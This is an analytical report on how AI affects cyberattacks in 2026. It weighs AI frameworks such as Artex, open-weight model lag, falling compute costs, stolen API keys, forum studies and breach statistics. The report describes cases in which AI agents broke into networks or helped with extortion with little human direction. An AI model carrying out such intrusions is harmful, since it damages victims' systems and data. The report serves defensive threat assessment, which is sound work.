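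These breaches do not show that AI has raised what the best attackers can do. State spies broke into US government systems long before they had AI, and officials have not shown that Artex found a way in that people would have missed. In late November the NCSC said that Artex and similar tools had exploited no new weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the tools search more thoroughly and learn quickly from failure, but are easy to detect. The NCSC's comment covers the incidents it had seen, which may not include the American ones.

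None of these groups is publicly known to have used a zero-day that AI found. The two students who reportedly found more than a dozen possible zero-days with Claude came closer, but finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

### Are the most advanced attacks out of sight?

The NCSC has consistently expected AI to improve familiar attacks. Its 2025 forecast, quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, predicted that AI would improve existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". The state cases fit that forecast well, and they are better evidence about attackers than any test of a model.

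The incidents of 2026 also reflect the models that attackers could get at the time. The Taiwan attackers built their system from open-source agents. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that public users face. If the strongest abilities reach attackers months or years after the first tests, the 2026 incidents are weak evidence of what attackers could do with the Astra models. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI announced its Zero Energy results.

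Restricted access may hold back the most capable states less than it holds back others. In 2025, the NCSC expected such states to have the resources to build their own offensive models. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. A state that used such a system well would have good reason to keep the results secret.

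Skilled attackers are also harder to catch. RAND's observation that most state-level intrusions go undiscovered for years applies with or without AI. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. The NCSC described noisy tools, but it may have noticed them because they were noisy and missed quieter ones.

A lack of sightings is weak evidence if attacks rarely become public, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose states carry out ten attacks a year with new AI-made methods, and each has a 5% chance of becoming public within the year. The chance that none becomes public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who initially thought ten such attacks and none were equally likely should still put the chance of ten at about 37% after a year without sightings. If each attack had a 30% chance of becoming public, that estimate would fall to about 3%.

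This reasoning allows for secret advanced attacks, but it is not evidence that they exist, because there would also be no public reports if no state had managed one.

Skilled attackers may also have little need for new methods. According to the NCSC's 2026 annual report, even state-linked hackers often got in through vulnerabilities that already had a fix. Using a rare technique risks exposing it, so it makes sense to save it for targets that nothing else can reach. The lack of new methods in known attacks may therefore reflect weak defences as much as the limits of AI. The evidence shows that AI has made familiar state attacks faster and that some models can now do original offensive work, but no public case shows a state using such work in an attack.

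### When finding flaws helps defenders

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. Once they fix it and users install the fix, the attacker can no longer exploit the flaw. Defenders also have information that outsiders usually lack, such as private source code and a full list of their own computers.

Defenders have begun to use these advantages. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real weaknesses. DROMOS, a British government project planned as a four-week trial, expanded into live systems and found hundreds of possible security problems. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the government was finding vulnerabilities that would previously have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An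 Opportunity For Security Teams*.

The benefit depends partly on how many flaws there are. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and defenders find and fix 80. An attacker who had found ten at random would have two left on average. If the program has 10,000 flaws, fixing 80 would leave the attacker with almost all ten. Attackers and defenders with similar models may find many of the same flaws, which would make defenders' work more useful than this example suggests.

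Fixes can also arrive too late. If attackers find a flaw first, they can use it until someone notices. Once a fix is published, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed it. The NCSC said in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks had already shrunk to days, according to ADS Group's *Report warns AI threats increasing cyber risk*.

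The table shows how many days an organisation is exposed if attackers start work when the fix comes out.

| Organisation installs the fix after | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 days exposed | 0 days exposed |
| 14 days | 0 days exposed | 11 days exposed |
| 60 days | 30 days exposed | 57 days exposed |
| Never | Exposed indefinitely | Exposed indefinitely |

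Faster attackers add the most exposure, 27 days, for the organisation that takes 60 days to install fixes, but it was already at risk. The organisation that takes 14 days used to be safe from this kind of attack and is now exposed for 11 days, although it installs fixes as quickly as before. A record number of fixes makes the problem worse because each one takes time to test and install.

In its annual report, the NCSC expects defenders who invest in using AI well to keep a "structural advantage", because they own their systems and can change them. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both could be right if defenders improve quickly enough. They are least likely to do so on old equipment whose makers no longer issue fixes. The NCSC expects attackers to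 use AI to exploit known flaws in such equipment at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

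## How soon do the best attackers' methods reach everyone else?

A method that only a few experts can use today may be available to thousands of people next year. As with crime kits, this happens once someone packages the method in a program that others can copy or buy. A higher ceiling can therefore lead to more attackers. Suppose the two attackers who reach level 6 in case B of the invented country sell their method as a tool. A year later, 40 people might be able to attack at level 6, while the original two have moved on to level 7.

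The sooner a method reaches ordinary criminals, the more potential victims they can use it against, because many won't have installed a fix after five weeks but will have replaced the vulnerable software after five years.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network even if the user made no mistake. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years when a group called the Shadow Brokers published it online on April 14, 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier.

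On May 12, four weeks after the leak, the WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer. NotPetya followed on June 27. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, so neither attack was the work of novices. But in May 2017, criminals were also using EternalBlue to install programs that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The same month, developers added a version to Metasploit, a free toolkit for security testers, which gave anyone who could use the toolkit an attack that had belonged to one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies.

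Secrecy had protected potential victims for years, but once it failed, other groups needed only weeks to start using the method. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before WannaCry struck, yet hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked it. NotPetya also reached some computers that had the fix, because it could reuse passwords it had stolen from other machines on the same network.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

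AI abilities can spread without a leak because several companies develop similar models and some publish the weights. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

The newest results on cyber tasks come from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe another estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from cyber tests into an index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers general ability, as does Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

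| Source | Basis of comparison | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on three simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | Several | About 4.4 months |
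| Raschka, December 2026 | Index of general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on AISI's three networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's files in November, a lag of about five months. Through most of 2025, AISI had estimated the lag at six to ten months.

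Open-weight models seem to be further behind on cyber tasks than on general ability, but the difference may not be real. Mantell and Stewart warn that some cyber scores come from only a few tests. Estimates of the lag in general ability also depend on the date. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its files came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. Other major releases on his list were between 71 and 175 days behind at release. All these estimates count from public releases, so open-weight models are even further behind the unreleased models that companies use internally.

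Even if the lag stays constant, attackers get stronger models over time, because open-weight models improve as fast as the closed ones they follow. GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's Zero Energy network, came out in November 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027. This is a rough projection, since progress is uneven and a developer can choose not to publish a model.

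A developer can also weaken a model before publishing it. Raj reports in *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. In Moonshot's own tests of finding and exploiting flaws, the weakened version scored 81% and the original 90.5%. This reduction is small, and anyone who has the model's files can train it further.

### Falling prices

An ability can be available to everyone and still cost too much for most criminals. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, present Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model that got 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18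 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

Suppose an attack needs $1,000 worth of computing. The table shows what it would cost later at three rates from Epoch AI: the average, the slowest (for games) and the fastest (for mathematics).

| Yearly fall in price | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold (games, slowest) | $1,000 | $143 | $20 |
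| 13-fold (average) | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |
| 19-fold (mathematics, fastest) | $1,000 | $53 | $3 |

Prices fall fastest when an AI ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, a task that starts at $1,000 would cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition lowers the price.

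Suppose one attempt in 20 succeeds. At the average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, the computing cost of each success falls from $20,000 to about $1,540 after a year and $118 after two. A company that would pay a $5,000 ransom is not worth attacking at first, but it is a year later, provided that computing is the main cost. The price of a criminal's time does not fall as fast, so negotiating ransoms and laundering money could become the larger expense.

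None of the five tests involved hacking, which may take a model many steps and repeated attempts, so the cost of cyberattacks may fall at a different rate. Some simulated attacks are already cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the model's fastest run on Zero Energy at about $50. If costs fell at the average rate, a typical $168 run would cost $13 after a year and $1 after two.

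### Stolen and resold access

Criminals can use closed models through stolen access keys, without waiting for open-weight models to catch up. Companies use these keys like passwords to reach the models, and the key's owner is billed for any use. Thieves use the keys themselves or sell access to others. According to Martin, the NCSC named illegal resellers and cheap open models as reasons AI attack tools are widely used.

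*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found attackers using stolen keys to run AI agents that searched for more keys. The victims paid for the computing, so the price of a model hardly mattered to the attackers.

Attackers also target the keys themselves. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to AI models. Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours and went after databases that held access keys.

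A stolen API key gives attackers immediate access to the newest public models, but it is less dependable than an open-weight model. The owner may notice the bill and cancel the key, and the developer's safeguards still apply.

### Artex and similar frameworks

An attack framework is software that connects an AI model to hacking tools and tracks its progress. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents choose and carry out the steps. In November 2026, the NCSC named six such frameworks in a warning about a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Artex was getting the most attention. All six were designed for red teaming, in which security testers attack an organisation with its permission to find its weaknesses.

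Artex runs on other developers' models. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), these can be closed models such as Claude and GPT or Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap versions of DeepSeek. When a better model comes out, attackers can switch to it and get better results without learning anything new. A framework can therefore remove much of the delay between a new model's release and its use by novices.

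The FBI says that Artex's developer released it in July 2026 (Greig says August) and that attackers were using it by August. EternalBlue spread about as quickly once it was public. Some Artex attacks took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining high-level access.

Both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex. Attackers seeking money used it against South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information about some 67,000 people. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for using Artex to attack the software company ConnectWise. The FBI first said in a notice that this attack gave access to the systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers. A later version of the notice, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins.

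The developer took Artex down on October 8 after reports of misuse, but other people had already copied it, and a commercial version remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels that were visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared in the data after October 8, so removing the original did not stop the spread. Some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't give the number of attackers. When police closed LabHost, its customers lost the service because LabHost ran it for them, but people who have a copy of Artex can run it themselves.

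The frameworks' agents supply much of the knowledge needed to use hacking tools, and they run the tools themselves. The FBI says that Artex lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. The NCSC says that the hacking tools the agents use "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. Both statements can be true, because an attacker who can get a tool may not know how to use it.

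### What slows the spread

Hardware is one obstacle, because the strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. A criminal who won't wait can rent larger computers, but the rental company may have records that the police can obtain.

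Attackers also need skill to run an attack well. In 2025 the NCSC expected only the most capable states to have the money, training data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt existing models. Artex fits this forecast, since it makes a complicated attack easy to start but sets off many alarms. Novices still find it hard to stay hidden, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may set off fewer alarms.

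Patches, which fix software flaws, can make a method useless before it becomes common. Suppose 100,000 computers have a flaw, and each month owners patch half of those still vulnerable. Attackers who need a month to get the method can still use it on 50,000 computers, but those who need a year can use it on only about 24. In practice, the last computers take much longer to fix, and some owners never install the patch. Attackers can also need much less than a month. Sophos describes one flaw that they exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing code that showed how.

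A patch could protect a computer against EternalBlue by fixing the flaw it exploited, but a patch cannot remove a model's general ability to find flaws. Once a model with that ability is released with open weights, the developer cannot recall the files, and attackers can keep using the model on other software.

Secrecy probably slows the spread of AI abilities less than it slowed the spread of EternalBlue, because competitors can develop similar abilities themselves. By October 2026, the best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic had never published. States may be able to keep their own models secret for longer, because outsiders don't know which abilities they would have to match.

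## Has AI brought more attackers in practice?

If AI had turned many novices into attackers, some of them would probably have talked about it on the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (March 2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas looked for such conversations in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They covered threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025.

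### What criminals wrote about AI

The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept all 97,895 threads with at least one match. Many of these may have had little to do with AI, because one passing mention was enough and the search words included general ones such as "model".

Hughes and colleagues then examined 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random from different periods and forums, and another 300 from different topics that a program had identified. An AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about vibe coding, which means having AI write software from instructions in ordinary language. About a fifth of these were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues warn that the threads picked by the model would give a misleading picture on their own, because the random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

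AI helped most in schemes that earn little from each victim or web page and so need many of them. People used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising money, to run social media bots and to write cheap e-books. Romance scammers used it to talk to more victims or make their deceptions more convincing. One forum member described answering messages in a cloned voice and occasionally holding a video call with a fake face. Even these schemes took a lot of human work, such as editing the text so that search engines would not mark it as spam.

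Most of the people who gained from using AI to program already had some skill. They used it for routine code that they would otherwise have looked up, often for lawful jobs or hobbies. Novices struggled because they couldn't tell which part of a program was wrong or what to ask for next. The many ready-made attack scripts on the forums also reduced their need for AI. When one member explained how he had used a model to disguise malware, another joked that such methods would make security analysts' work easy.

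Hughes and colleagues described two ways AI might change cybercrime. In one, a single person could automate a criminal business that now takes a gang to run. In the other, which they called "vibercrime", coding assistants would help more beginners enter without changing how the business works. By the end of 2025 they saw only faint signs of either. They found no credible account of a model discovering a new software flaw, and no market for AI that would set up servers or launder money.

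Criminals also sold chatbots advertised as made for crime, the best known of which was WormGPT. Many forum members asked for free access, but few reported doing anything useful with the chatbots. The apparent developers of one eventually admitted that it did nothing an unrestricted version of ChatGPT could not do. Discussion of these products declined from early 2024.

AI tutors may recruit fewer attackers than their technical abilities suggest, partly because many newcomers want company as well as knowledge, and an AI tutor is a poor substitute for a group of friends. Hughes and colleagues found that learning to hack on a forum is partly a social activity, and that members resented replies written by chatbots.

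### How much the forum study can rule out

People who make money with AI may keep quiet about it, but Hughes and colleagues argue that success would bring status on the forums and that someone would soon start selling guides or tools based on it. In spam and bots, where AI did help, members discussed their methods at length. These are good reasons to doubt that many newcomers went unnoticed, though a few could have.

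If 1,000 of the 97,895 threads described a novice's first successful attack with AI, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 100 threads did, the chance would be about 26%. Using a model to search all the threads for vibe coding improved these odds, but the model was unreliable and may have missed some of these threads.

The study also covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out private groups and serious criminal organisations, and some of the trade may have moved to services such as Telegram. Its date is a bigger limitation for judging late 2026, because the last threads are from seven months before Artex came out and also predate the agent that solved RAND's challenges with almost no human help. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that 2026 might bring a major change. Their work is strong evidence that chatbots had not transformed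 ordinary cybercrime by the end of 2025, but it provides little evidence about agents since then.

AI could also add attackers indirectly, if layoffs push skilled programmers into crime, as Hughes and colleagues suggest they could. These newcomers would be more capable than typical novices. From mid-2025, forum members worried increasingly about losing programming jobs to AI, and one complained that he could no longer find freelance work because so many vibe coders were competing for it. The researchers give no figures for how many people have turned to crime for this reason.

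The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes another danger that the researchers consider more pressing. Companies are adopting poorly secured AI agents and badly written AI-generated software, which criminals could attack with little skill. More people would then be able to carry out attacks because the targets had become easier, and a study of criminals' tools could miss this change.

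### Criminals who relied on AI

A few unskilled criminals benefited greatly from AI even before the end of the period covered by the forum study. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, Anthropic described a seller, apparently based in Britain, who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write or repair the more difficult parts without Claude. In this case, AI added a supplier to the criminal market, and each buyer could become another attacker. But an advertisement does not show that anyone bought the ransomware or used it successfully.

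The same report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic stressed that one person had done work that would normally take a team. The person may already have had some skill, so this case is better evidence of AI increasing an attacker's output than of it turning a novice into an attacker.

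Amazon reported a larger campaign in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026). FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. A Russian-speaking attacker or small group got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical ability. The attacker relied on several commercial AI services, guessed weak passwords on devices left open to the internet, and moved on when a network was well defended.

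Around the same time, an attacker used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, according to the Israeli security company Gambit Security. Gambit did not identify the attacker, so it is hard to tell whether they were a beginner or an experienced hacker saving time. The case is therefore stronger evidence that AI helped with a serious theft than that it created a new attacker.

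Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker did very little. The attacker named the organisation and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without suggesting where to look or how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a common kind of website flaw. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, pointed out how rudimentary the instructions were.

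Short instructions do not prove that someone lacks skill, because an expert who trusts the agent might write the same few words as a beginner. To show that AI had added an attacker, investigators would need to know what the person could and would have done without it. The case of the British ransomware seller comes closest to showing this, because Anthropic could see that the seller did not understand the work. The FortiGate attacker might have guessed passwords with ordinary tools without AI, though probably on fewer devices.

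These five show that some criminals depend on AI, but not how many, because companies prefer to publish striking cases.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, officials could not say whether AI was making attacks more frequent. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large international group of experts published in February, called AI's effect on the frequency of attacks unknown. Software makers released record numbers of fixes over the summer, but in September Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3 he reported that experts still had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, even as the NCSC's head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents.

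The assessment changed three weeks later, on November 24, when three NCSC officials wrote that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents ranging from outages to attackers taking over systems. The attackers used known weaknesses. According to Martin, the NCSC said that AI could find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

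The two November statements seem to conflict, since a rise that began in September should have been visible by November 3. Delay may be part of the explanation, because victims need time to discover an attack and investigators need more time to work out that an AI agent carried it out.

The statements may also describe different quantities. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month, 20 of which involve AI. If existing attackers start using AI in another 180, AI-assisted attacks rise tenfold while the total stays at 1,000. Officials could then truthfully report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and no rise overall. The NCSC published no figures with its warning, so the size of the increase is unclear.

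American agencies followed in early December. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local government and critical infrastructure. On December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October, but it did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI also gave no count of incidents, and that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

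The FBI published 102 internet addresses for defenders to look out for, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). This count doesn't show how many attackers there were, because one attacker can rent dozens of addresses and several attackers can use the same one.

These warnings are better evidence of a real increase than any individual case, because agencies in two countries described similar attacks over the same period. But they are less independent than they look, because the two governments share intelligence, were watching for the same few tools and had publicly said they expected a rise.

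### Japan's breach reports

Japan has published the most detailed numbers. Companies there must report a leak of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. The table combines the commission's figures as reported in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

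| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April, May and June 2026 | Under 200 in each month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| October 1–16, 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of reports in early October was five times September's and at least seven times the spring rate. Reports had been growing since July, but much more slowly. Xinhua suggests the true scale could be larger, because finance and telecommunications companies report elsewhere.

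A change in reporting rules is an unlikely cause, because companies had the same duty to report in spring. But publicity may have made them more careful to fulfil it. A manager who reads every day about breaches at well-known companies may check systems that nobody has looked at for months. If the check finds an intrusion from June, the report still counts towards October. Such checks can produce a sudden jump in reports, but they would have to be very effective to multiply reports by five in a few weeks.

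One attack can also produce many reports. On November 13 someone attacked KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, and caused data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed its own report, the attack would have produced more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October. It came too late to affect the October figure, but smaller attacks on shared services may have.

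Until the summer, a private survey by MM Research Institute counted fewer than ten breaches a month at companies that provide cloud services to other businesses, such as sending out marketing emails. In November it counted 52, about a fifth of the 237 breaches it recorded that month.

Existing attackers may also have started targeting Japan. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that AI has removed the language barrier that made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. When an existing gang adds Japanese companies to its targets, Japan faces more attackers, but the number worldwide stays the same.

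The language explanation fits the long-term trend better than the jump in October. Models could translate Japanese well years before 2026, so criminals who needed only a translator could have started earlier. An agent that reads Japanese pages, finds a flaw and exploits it is a bigger change, and attackers began using Artex only about two months before the jump. Britain's NCSC dates the rise in Britain to September, and English-speaking criminals never needed a translator to attack British companies. A new kind of tool therefore explains the timing better, but the timing doesn't show whether newcomers or experienced criminals were using the tool. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches probably involved AI, but gives no number.

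### More ransomware victims without more ransom

Researchers can compare the number of ransomware victims with the money that attackers make. Many gangs name their victims on websites where they threaten to publish stolen data, so researchers can count both the gangs and their claimed victims. Researchers can also trace payments, because cryptocurrency transactions are public.

In its *2026 Crypto Crime Report*, Chainalysis estimated that ransomware victims paid about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than the $892 million of 2024. Over the same period, the number of victims claimed by gangs rose by about 50%, so the average income per claimed victim fell by nearly 40%. The security company GuidePoint counted more than 120 named ransomware groups in 2025, the most it had recorded in a year.

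If newcomers were crowding into the trade, Herley and Florêncio's comparison with overfishing would predict this pattern of more groups sharing less money. We would also expect it if AI or easier recruitment had brought in less capable criminals, who choose poorer victims or negotiate badly. But victims may instead have become less willing to pay, for instance because they kept better backups. Existing gangs would then have to attack more companies to earn the same amount, and the number of victims would rise without any newcomers.

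The number of groups is an especially poor measure of the number of attackers. When police disrupt a large ransomware service, its affiliates often move to smaller ones or start their own. If a service with 60 affiliates splits into three with 20 each, the number of groups triples and the number of attackers stays the same. Gangs also change their names, and one affiliate can work for several at once.

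Gangs' claims about their victims are unreliable too. Gangs sometimes name companies they did not break into, and a victim who pays quickly may never appear on a gang's website. Estimates of payments tend to rise later, as researchers link more cryptocurrency accounts to criminals. Chainalysis raised its total for 2024 from about $814 million to $892 million. A revision of the same size would bring 2025 to about $900 million, slightly more than in 2024. The safer conclusion is that payments stayed roughly level while the number of claimed victims rose sharply.

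None of this shows what AI contributed. The yearly figures end before autumn 2026, and the number of groups also grew in earlier years for other reasons, including police action against the largest services.

### Why counts of attacks do not give counts of attackers

The number of breach reports depends on much more than how many people attack. It can be written as a product:

reports = attackers × attempts per attacker × share that succeed × victims per successful attack × share of victims who find and report the breach

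The table shows two invented ways for monthly reports to rise eightfold.

| | Before | Eight times as many attackers | The same attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Attempts by each | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Victims per successful attack | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Share who find and report it | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Reports | 100 | 800 | 800 |

In the last column, the number of attackers stays the same but three other factors double, which together produces as many reports as an eightfold increase in attackers. The FortiGate campaign is a real example of the gap between the number of reports and the number of attackers, since more than 600 compromised devices were traced to one person or a small group.

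Investigators can try to estimate the number of attackers by recognising the same ones in different attacks. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose investigators identify 200 attackers in September and 150 in October, and 30 of the October group had also appeared in September. Since a fifth of the October group had been seen before, September's 200 attackers seem to be about a fifth of the total. The estimate is therefore 200 × 150 / 30, or 1,000 attackers.

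This method works only if investigators can recognise an attacker they have seen before, and AI makes that harder, as Murphy and Stone expected. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack. If investigators therefore recognised only 10 of the 30 repeat attackers, the estimate would triple to 3,000 even though there were no new attackers.

Shared tools cause the opposite mistake. If many people use the same attack framework in its standard form, their attacks can look like the work of one group. Suppose investigators wrongly match 20 newcomers with attackers they saw in September. The overlap grows from 30 to 50, and the estimate falls to 600. AI can push the estimate in either direction, so a change in it may reflect different tools rather than a different number of criminals.

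Arrests would give better information about who the attackers are, since the police can find out what a suspect knew and had done before. But arrests come months or years after the attacks, and careless newcomers are probably easier to catch than professionals. If novices made up a growing share of those arrested, the reason could simply be that experienced criminals were using AI to hide better.

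The most directly supported explanation for the rise in autumn 2026 is that each attacker can now make more attacks. NCSC officials emphasised how quickly, cheaply and persistently attackers could now work. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC also expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without changing their goals much. Johnson says CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Groups like these can make many more attacks without recruiting anyone.

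However, this evidence over-represents established attackers, because security companies follow groups they can recognise over time and may never name a novice who attacks two small firms and gives up. Defenders usually see what an attack did to their systems, and an attack by an agent may look the same whether a professional or a beginner started it. The agencies' reports make it likely that AI-assisted attacks increased, and individual cases show that some of the people behind them depend on AI. It is still unknown how many of these people would never have attacked anyone without it.

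## Which does more harm, more attackers or better ones?

Even an accurate count of new attackers would not show how much harm they do, because a thousand beginners may cause less damage than one expert team. One way to compare them is to multiply four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Expected harm is an average over many possible years, so the harm in any one year may be far higher or lower. AI can raise all four factors. Newcomers increase the number of attackers, and AI agents let each attacker make more attempts. Better attackers succeed more often, or do more damage by reaching more valuable targets.

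*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula to calculate the harm AI adds, subtracting the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. In its main calculations, AI can change the number of attacks and their chance of success, but not the damage each successful attack does. This keeps the calculations simple but leaves out the extra damage attackers can do when they move on to bigger targets.

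### Putting numbers into the formula

In a December 2025 study led by SaferAI, Murray and colleagues applied the formula to ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The table shows their estimates assuming AI gives attackers no real help.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | About 200 gangs of this size, narrowed down to those that attack such companies in one particular way |
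| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | The time an attack takes, past attacks, and how often a gang needs to be paid |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine steps in a row, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $650,000 for recovery, plus an average ransom of $165,000 |

Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year. The average ransom is low because Murray and colleagues assumed that only 30% of victims pay. They were unsure about most of the inputs, since criminals rarely disclose failed attacks. They thought there could plausibly be from one to 40 gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts.

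### Adding AI to the estimates

Murray and colleagues built nine models like this one, covering attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. They used two sets of test tasks to represent what AI can do. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They asked experts to estimate each factor's value if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones.

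Nine human experts answered these questions for the ransomware model above, discussed their answers and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the study had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of expert, such as a malware analyst. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from them.

The table shows how the best AI of October 2025 changed the results, compared with no useful AI.

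| Scenario | Attackers | Chance of success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect payments | OC1 | Higher | Higher |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Not higher | Higher |
| Stealing access to sell to others | OC2 | Higher | Higher |
| Knocking services offline | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against a smaller company | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | OC3 | Higher | Lower |
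| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
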